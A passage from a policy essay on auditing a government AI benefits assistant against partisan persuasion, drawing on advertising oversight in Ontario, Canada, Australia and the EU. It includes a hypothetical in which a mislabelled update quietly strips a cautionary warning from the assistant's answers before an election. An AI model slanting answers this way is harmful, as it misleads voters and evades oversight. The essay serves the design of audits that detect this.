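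The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Review of Government Advertising* (2025) prints the original test beside the current one. Under the original test, an advertisement had to serve a listed purpose, such as telling people about a programme or their legal rights. It failed if a primary objective was to make the governing party look good or a critic of the government look bad, or if, in the auditor's opinion, a primary objective was to promote that party's partisan interests.

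The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario reviewed more than 7,200 advertisements in the first decade of reviews and rejected fewer than 1 per cent, according to its *Government ads could become partisan, Auditor General says in special report* (2015). Either the office was lenient, or ministries avoided making advertisements they expected it to reject.

In 2015 a Liberal government replaced the auditor's judgement with a checklist. An advertisement is now partisan only if it contains one of these:

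- the name, voice or image of a minister or another member of the legislature;
- the name or logo of a recognised party;
- criticism of a party or member that it directly identifies;
- a significant amount of the governing party's colour.

The Auditor General's office must approve anything else that carries the required "paid for by" statement, even if it is inaccurate or boastful. Bonnie Lysyk, the Auditor General at the time, warned that people would ask how the office could have approved such advertisements. She said she would ask the government to relieve her of the duty, but the office still has it.

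The office now approves advertisements and then reports which ones it would have rejected under the original test.

| Financial year | Total spending | Campaigns that would have failed the original test |
|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | C$33.7 million | About C$25 million, or three quarters |
| 2024/25 | C$111.9 million | Nine campaigns, C$43 million, or 38 per cent |
| 2025/26 | C$114.8 million | Five campaigns, at least C$40.7 million, or 35 per cent |

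The first of these assessments comes from The Canadian Press' *Most Ontario government ads last year were partisan*, and the latest spending figures come from the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Review of Government Advertising* (2026). The rejection rate under the original test had been below 1 per cent, so shares this large suggest that the test had deterred ministries from partisan advertising, though different governments may also have had different habits. One approved advertisement, aimed at the general public, claimed that more people were working than ever before, "taking home bigger paycheques". It offered no information about a service.

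In the tenant's case, the checklist would pass the defence of the housing benefit and reject the electoral answer because it names the Civic Party. For the same reason, it would reject an honest reply about whether the benefit will survive the election. A language model could easily learn to praise the government without using any item on the list.

The Act doesn't currently cover a state assistant. It applies to paid advertisements and unaddressed bulk mail, and a regulation exempts social media and search advertising. But the cabinet can add new classes of messages by regulation, so covering chatbots might not require a new statute. Regulations can also let a ministry describe the variations of a digital advertisement instead of submitting each one, which is close to approving a system that writes messages.

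### Canada's federal review

In 2016 Canada's federal government began sending advertising campaigns with budgets above C$500,000 to Advertising Standards Canada, a non-profit body that administers the industry's code (Government of Canada, 2016). The threshold is now C$250,000 (Government of Canada, *Advertising oversight mechanism*). The federal test is broader than Ontario's checklist. The Government of Canada's *Advertising review criteria* prohibits advertisements that praise the government or give a general impression of promoting a party's interests.

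The reviewers rarely object on those grounds. The Government of Canada's *Review results and decisions for past fiscal years* lists 1,883 items reviewed in 2024–25 and 13 recommended changes, all described as corrections for accuracy. In the first quarter of 2026–27, reviewers made 12 recommendations across 1,137 items, all under the criterion that covers objectivity and facts (Government of Canada's *Advertising review results and decisions*). Some changes labelled as accuracy corrections may be judgements about tone, since one removed the slogan "Accessible. Affordable. Essential." from advertisements for a dental plan.

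The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Oversight of Government of Canada Advertising* (2019) found that the early reviews were not thorough. In a sample of 23 files, auditors found no case where reviewers had asked for evidence for a factual claim. A department could also avoid outside review by splitting one large campaign into several small ones. The audit argued that cost is a poor guide to partisanship, because an expensive campaign about handwashing is less risky than a cheap one about climate change. Cost is an especially poor guide for a state assistant, because each additional answer costs almost nothing.

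The federal review has a larger gap for chatbots. It covers only communication that the government pays to place in the media, so it does not cover anything on a government's own website. *Governing AI Persuasion*, Lin's policy brief for the Quebec research institute Mila, points out that Canada's election law has a similar gap for chatbots on a party's own site.

Complaints would not fill the gap. In 2019 the department that made an advertisement also answered complaints about it. The Government of Canada says a committee of officials now answers them, and its *Findings of the review committee* (2025) records no complaints about partisanship between April and September 2025. People can complain about a billboard because they can see it, but few would know that an assistant had left something out of its answer.

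### Australia's changing arrangements

Australia's Auditor-General used to report on whether planned government advertising campaigns above A$250,000 followed the government's guidelines. In 2010 the government ended that role and set up an Independent Communications Committee to advise agency heads, who then certify their own campaigns, according to Government Career's *ANAO reports on government advertising*. The government suspended all outside advice from November 2013 to February 2015. The Australian National Audit Office later found that the revived committee reviewed campaigns too early to give agency heads much confidence in the final versions.

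Anyone who approved a state assistant only once, at its launch, would face the same problem. The arrangement was still in place in June 2026, according to the Australian Department of Finance's brief *Government Advertising* (2026). Browne (2025) reports that a recent audit found three campaigns "largely compliant", but argues that the rules demand too little.

New South Wales separates reviewing campaigns in advance from auditing them. State law bans political advertising, requires a peer review before each campaign, and requires the Auditor-General to examine some government advertising every year, according to the Audit Office of NSW's *Government advertising 2024–25*. The auditor therefore never has to judge a campaign that the same office has already approved, which was part of Lysyk's worry in Ontario.

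### The European Union's rules on political advertising

Regulation (EU) 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires disclosure instead of advance approval. A political advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political and names its sponsor. Where relevant, the label must also name the election or bill the advertisement concerns and disclose any targeting. A linked notice gives details such as the amount spent. Companies that provide advertising services must keep their records for seven years.

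Online, a sponsor may use personal data to target political advertisements only if it collected the data from the people concerned and they explicitly consented to that use. Profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions or religion, is forbidden. As a side effect of the rules, major platforms stopped accepting all political advertising in the EU, as Erikson notes.

The regulation covers messages that are "liable and designed" to influence a vote or the making of a law, including messages an organisation produces in-house. It is therefore broader than the Canadian review, which applies only to paid placements. The regulation would probably cover the European Commission's advertisements for its child-protection bill if they ran today.

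Official information from public authorities is exempt unless it is liable and designed to influence a vote or a law. Official messages about how and when to vote have a separate exemption. An answer that tells the tenant how to claim €140 is therefore exempt, while the electoral answer should lose the exemption. The answer defending the benefit might or might not be exempt.

The word "designed" is a problem for AI. If an assistant favours the government because of its training or a badly ranked set of documents, its answers may be liable to influence votes even though nobody designed them to. The ministry could then keep the exemption. The regulation's records and limits on targeting are worth copying for state assistants, but a rule for a ministry should not require proof of design.

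### Approving the system instead of each message

An auditor can approve the settings that produce the assistant's answers, but can't read five million answers before the assistant sends them. The design below combines parts of the existing systems, though nobody appears to have tried the whole design.

| Part | Nearest existing rule | Version for a state assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Ontario's option to describe variations of an advertisement | The auditor approves instructions, sources, filters and rules for contacting people |
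| Public log | Canada's published review results | The ministry publishes every change, including updates by the supplier |
| Sealed records | The EU's seven-year records | The system locks away a random sample of conversations |
| Pre-election freeze | Ontario's and Canada's advertising limits | The settings stop changing, but the service continues |
| Live access | The Ontario auditor's right to examine records | The auditor can read settings and run tests without asking |
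| Suspension | Ontario's ban on advertisements that fail review | The auditor can restore the last approved version |

Lin proposes that political parties and other campaigners keep a written "instruction set" and show it to the election authority on request, but they would not need approval for it. It would list what their chatbot may promote or oppose and which claims it must avoid. A ministry should need approval for its instructions, and the auditor should first test them on the actual model, because the same words can have different effects on different models.

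The ministry should need the auditor's explicit approval before it changes the assistant. Treating an auditor's silence as approval is reasonable for an advertisement, because otherwise a slow auditor could stop the ministry from speaking. But an assistant can keep running on its previous settings while the ministry waits. Corrections to payment rates and security repairs should take effect at once and be reviewed afterwards.

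The public log should list the date, text and reason for each change, and the official who approved it. The ministry may need to withhold details that would help an attacker, but the auditor should see them.

Keeping conversation records is harder to justify, because people tell a benefits office about illness, debt and family trouble. America.gov reportedly saves none. A compromise is to keep one conversation in 100, remove names, and encrypt the sample so that the ministry cannot open it without both the auditor and the data protection authority. Out of five million conversations, the sample would hold 50,000, and if one in 100 contained electoral advocacy, it would include about 500 examples. The authority could delete the sample once the period for challenging the election had passed.

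A random sample of conversations would rarely include a particular complainant's. The assistant should therefore let every user download a digitally signed copy of their conversation, so that a tenant with a complaint could prove what the assistant had written even if the ministry kept no record.

### Freezing the settings before an election

Ontario bars most reviewable advertising from the formal start of a general election campaign until polling day, and also for the 60 days before the campaign if the election is on its scheduled date. A federal answer recorded on openparliament.ca describes a ban on advertising for 90 days before a fixed election date. Switching off a benefits assistant for that long would hurt the people who depend on it. Freezing its settings would harm them much less, so the freeze can be fairly long.

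Early elections are a weak point because a government knows the date before anyone else. Ontario's extra 60 days did not apply to its early election of February 2025. When a government calls an early election, the auditor could review every change made to the assistant in the previous 60 days and reverse any that favoured one side.

The emergency exception has to be narrow. Ontario exempts anything "time sensitive", and the Australian Department of Finance's *Australian Government Guidelines on Advertising and Information Campaigns* (2025) let the responsible minister exempt a campaign for an emergency, extreme urgency or any "other compelling reason". That last ground is broad enough that a minister close to an election could probably use it. Limiting the exception to threats to life, health, property or the service's security would be safer. The ministry could make an emergency change immediately,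 but would have to tell the auditor the same day, and the change would lapse after a week unless the auditor confirmed it.

### A disputed update

Suppose the housing ministry corrects an outdated rent figure 25 days before the election, which the freeze allows. The same update ranks the ministry's press release about the official review above the review itself. The update appears in the public log as "rent data corrected".

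That night the auditor's automatic test sends the assistant 200 questions about the benefit from accounts that look like ordinary users'. Before the update, 170 answers included the review's warning that it was too early to be sure about rents, but now only 60 do. A tenant whose answer changed from the day before also sends the auditor signed copies of both answers.

In the morning the auditor runs the old and new settings side by side. With only the rent figure changed, 168 answers still contain the warning, but adding the new ranking reduces that to 61. The ministry says the press release is easier to read, which may be true. By the evening of the second day the auditor has suspended the new ranking and left the corrected figure in place, without having to decide whether anyone meant to help the government.

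The auditor can then use the sealed sample to estimate how many people missed the warning. If 60,000 people asked about the benefit in those two days, the sample contains about 600 of their conversations. If 420 of those lack the warning, about 42,000 people probably didn't see it. Under the old settings the number would have been about 9,000, so the update kept the warning from roughly 33,000 people.

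The remedy should reach those people before they vote. The assistant could place a short correction above every answer about the benefit until polling day and send it to users who had signed in. The ministry could appeal to a judge within two days, but the old ranking would stay in place meanwhile. An investigation into whether the official named in the log had a partisan purpose can wait until after the election.

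The auditor must also be able to publish the finding immediately. Ontario's auditor reports through the Speaker, who may hold a report until the tenth day of the next session if the legislature is not sitting. SBS's *Scrutiny takes a break during campaign* reported that Australia's Auditor-General could not present an audit of government advertising during the 2016 campaign because parliament had been dissolved. The report came out only after the election.

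Suspension also carries the risk that an auditor will misread the evidence and remove a useful change, or appear to take the opposition's side shortly before a vote. Restoring an earlier approved version limits the damage, because citizens still get answers and the auditor does not write them.

### Three choices for parliament

What auditors must check depends on what parliament allows the assistant to do. If parliament forbade any discussion of contested policy, the assistant would state the tenant's entitlement, explain how to apply, and link to official records for everything else. This rule is the easiest to check, because anyone can ask a forbidden question and see whether the assistant refuses. It also limits the harm from an error or a bad instruction.

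But somebody has to decide what counts as contested. If a party's criticism is enough, the opposition can silence the assistant on any subject by attacking it. If ministers decide, they can keep the assistant from reporting bad news by declaring it contested. The tenant with a two-year lease would also have to look elsewhere for a comparison with the tax credit, perhaps to a commercial chatbot that no public auditor examines.

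Parliament could instead let the assistant answer questions about policy but forbid unsolicited or personalized persuasion. If the tenant asks why the government introduced the benefit, the assistant gives the stated reasons and the main objections. If the tenant asks only how much it pays, the assistant adds nothing about the government's record. It may use personal data to calculate an entitlement, or to mention another benefit if it applies the same eligibility rule to everyone, but not to choose which arguments to present.

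This keeps most of the assistant's usefulness and fits what citizens reasonably expect from a public office. But auditors would have to keep interpreting the boundary, because a sentence like "You would receive €140 a month" is both a personal calculation and a strong argument for the policy. A balanced answer can also leave out an inconvenient fact, so the rule would still need tests for omissions. Banning personalization would not make a slanted answer harmless, since personalization added little to persuasion in the British experiments.

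The most permissive choice is to let the assistant answer questions and tailor persuasion to each person, subject to audit. Elected governments have programmes to carry out, and some public campaigns, such as those for vaccination, work by changing minds. An assistant that could answer a tenant's worry about a policy might correct false beliefs that a general leaflet would miss. If the audit worked, the public would get these benefits, and the auditor would stop the assistant when it began to help a political party.

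That relies heavily on an audit that nobody has yet carried out in full. The auditor would have to judge whether millions of different arguments were fair, using sensitive data about the people who received them. If a government later weakened the audit, as Ontario's did, citizens would have little protection from a persuasive system. By contrast, people can check for themselves whether the assistant obeys a ban on contested subjects, and can at least notice political material they did not ask for.

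For a general-purpose state assistant, the middle choice seems best, backed by the full audit. A health ministry that wants to persuade people to get vaccinated could seek separate approval for a clearly labelled campaign run outside the election period.

### Suppliers' terms as a further check

A ministry that builds its assistant on a commercial model also has to follow the supplier's rules. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbid anyone to use its services for mass messages that directly or implicitly support or oppose a candidate, party or ballot measure. They specifically ban public-facing campaign chatbots, individualized campaign messages, and using the services to decide which voters get which messages. The ban on such messages applies even if a person checks them before they are sent.

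These terms are stricter in some ways than the law in many countries. They should cover the electoral answer to the tenant, even though it never asks for a vote, if the assistant sends such answers at scale. They probably don't cover a defence of the housing benefit outside a referendum, because the definition of campaigning concerns candidates, parties and ballot measures. It is also unclear whether they cover the neutral reminder sent mainly to persuadable voters, since its purpose may be to win votes but its text isn't a campaign message.

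Enforcement is the weaker part. A breach can lead to account restrictions or other penalties, but the company has to notice it first, and it may hesitate to punish a government that is both a large customer and its regulator. Cutting off the account could also take down a service that people need to claim benefits. A ministry could also move to another supplier, or run an open model on its own computers, where no company can close its account.

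Suppliers' terms of use are a useful extra safeguard, especially against a minister who wants a campaign tool quickly. A procurement contract could strengthen them by requiring the supplier to tell the auditor about suspected violations and every model update. But parliament and the courts should decide what an elected government may tell its citizens, rather than a company, often a foreign one.

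### When a government chooses its own auditor

An auditor general is probably the best body to lead the audits, because the office already has the right to see government records and has experience reporting unwelcome findings. It would need technical staff, help from the election commission during campaigns, and help from the data protection authority when reviewing users' conversations. It could leave the initial approval to the election commission, so that it doesn't audit its own decisions, and keep responsibility for later checks and the power to suspend the assistant.

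None of these bodies can protect citizens if the government can easily change their powers. Ontario's auditor remained independent, but the legislature replaced the auditor's test for government ads with a weaker one. Parties also tend to drop their objections to government advertising once they control it. Doug Ford promised in 2018, while his party was in opposition, to restore the stricter rules, but his government kept the weaker ones (Pereira, 2026, *Ontario government ad spending at record high*).

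Ontario's government has also reduced scrutiny elsewhere. A bill it introduced in November 2025 ended the requirement for the auditor to conduct a pre-election review (Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, 2025). In September 2026, the province's transparency watchdog warned that the government was increasingly avoiding the watchdog's orders and that the watchdog could not enforce them (Woodward, 2026, *Ontario transparency watchdog warns government is dodging its orders*). An auditor who must request each log from a ministry could face the same problem, so the auditor's access should be built into the system from the start.

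Parliament could appoint the auditor for a single fixed term with the consent of the main opposition parties, and set the office's budget without the ministry's involvement. If the parties could not agree, senior judges could choose from a shortlist, so neither side could keep the post empty. Parliament could also require any law weakening the audit to wait until after the next general election, when the government that passed it might be in opposition. In many countries, a later majority could repeal that rule, but it would have to do so openly.

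Opposition parties and outside researchers should also have the right to test the assistant themselves and to ask a court for an urgent order. They could then compare its answers, publish what they found and take the evidence to a judge even if the auditor became too close to the government.
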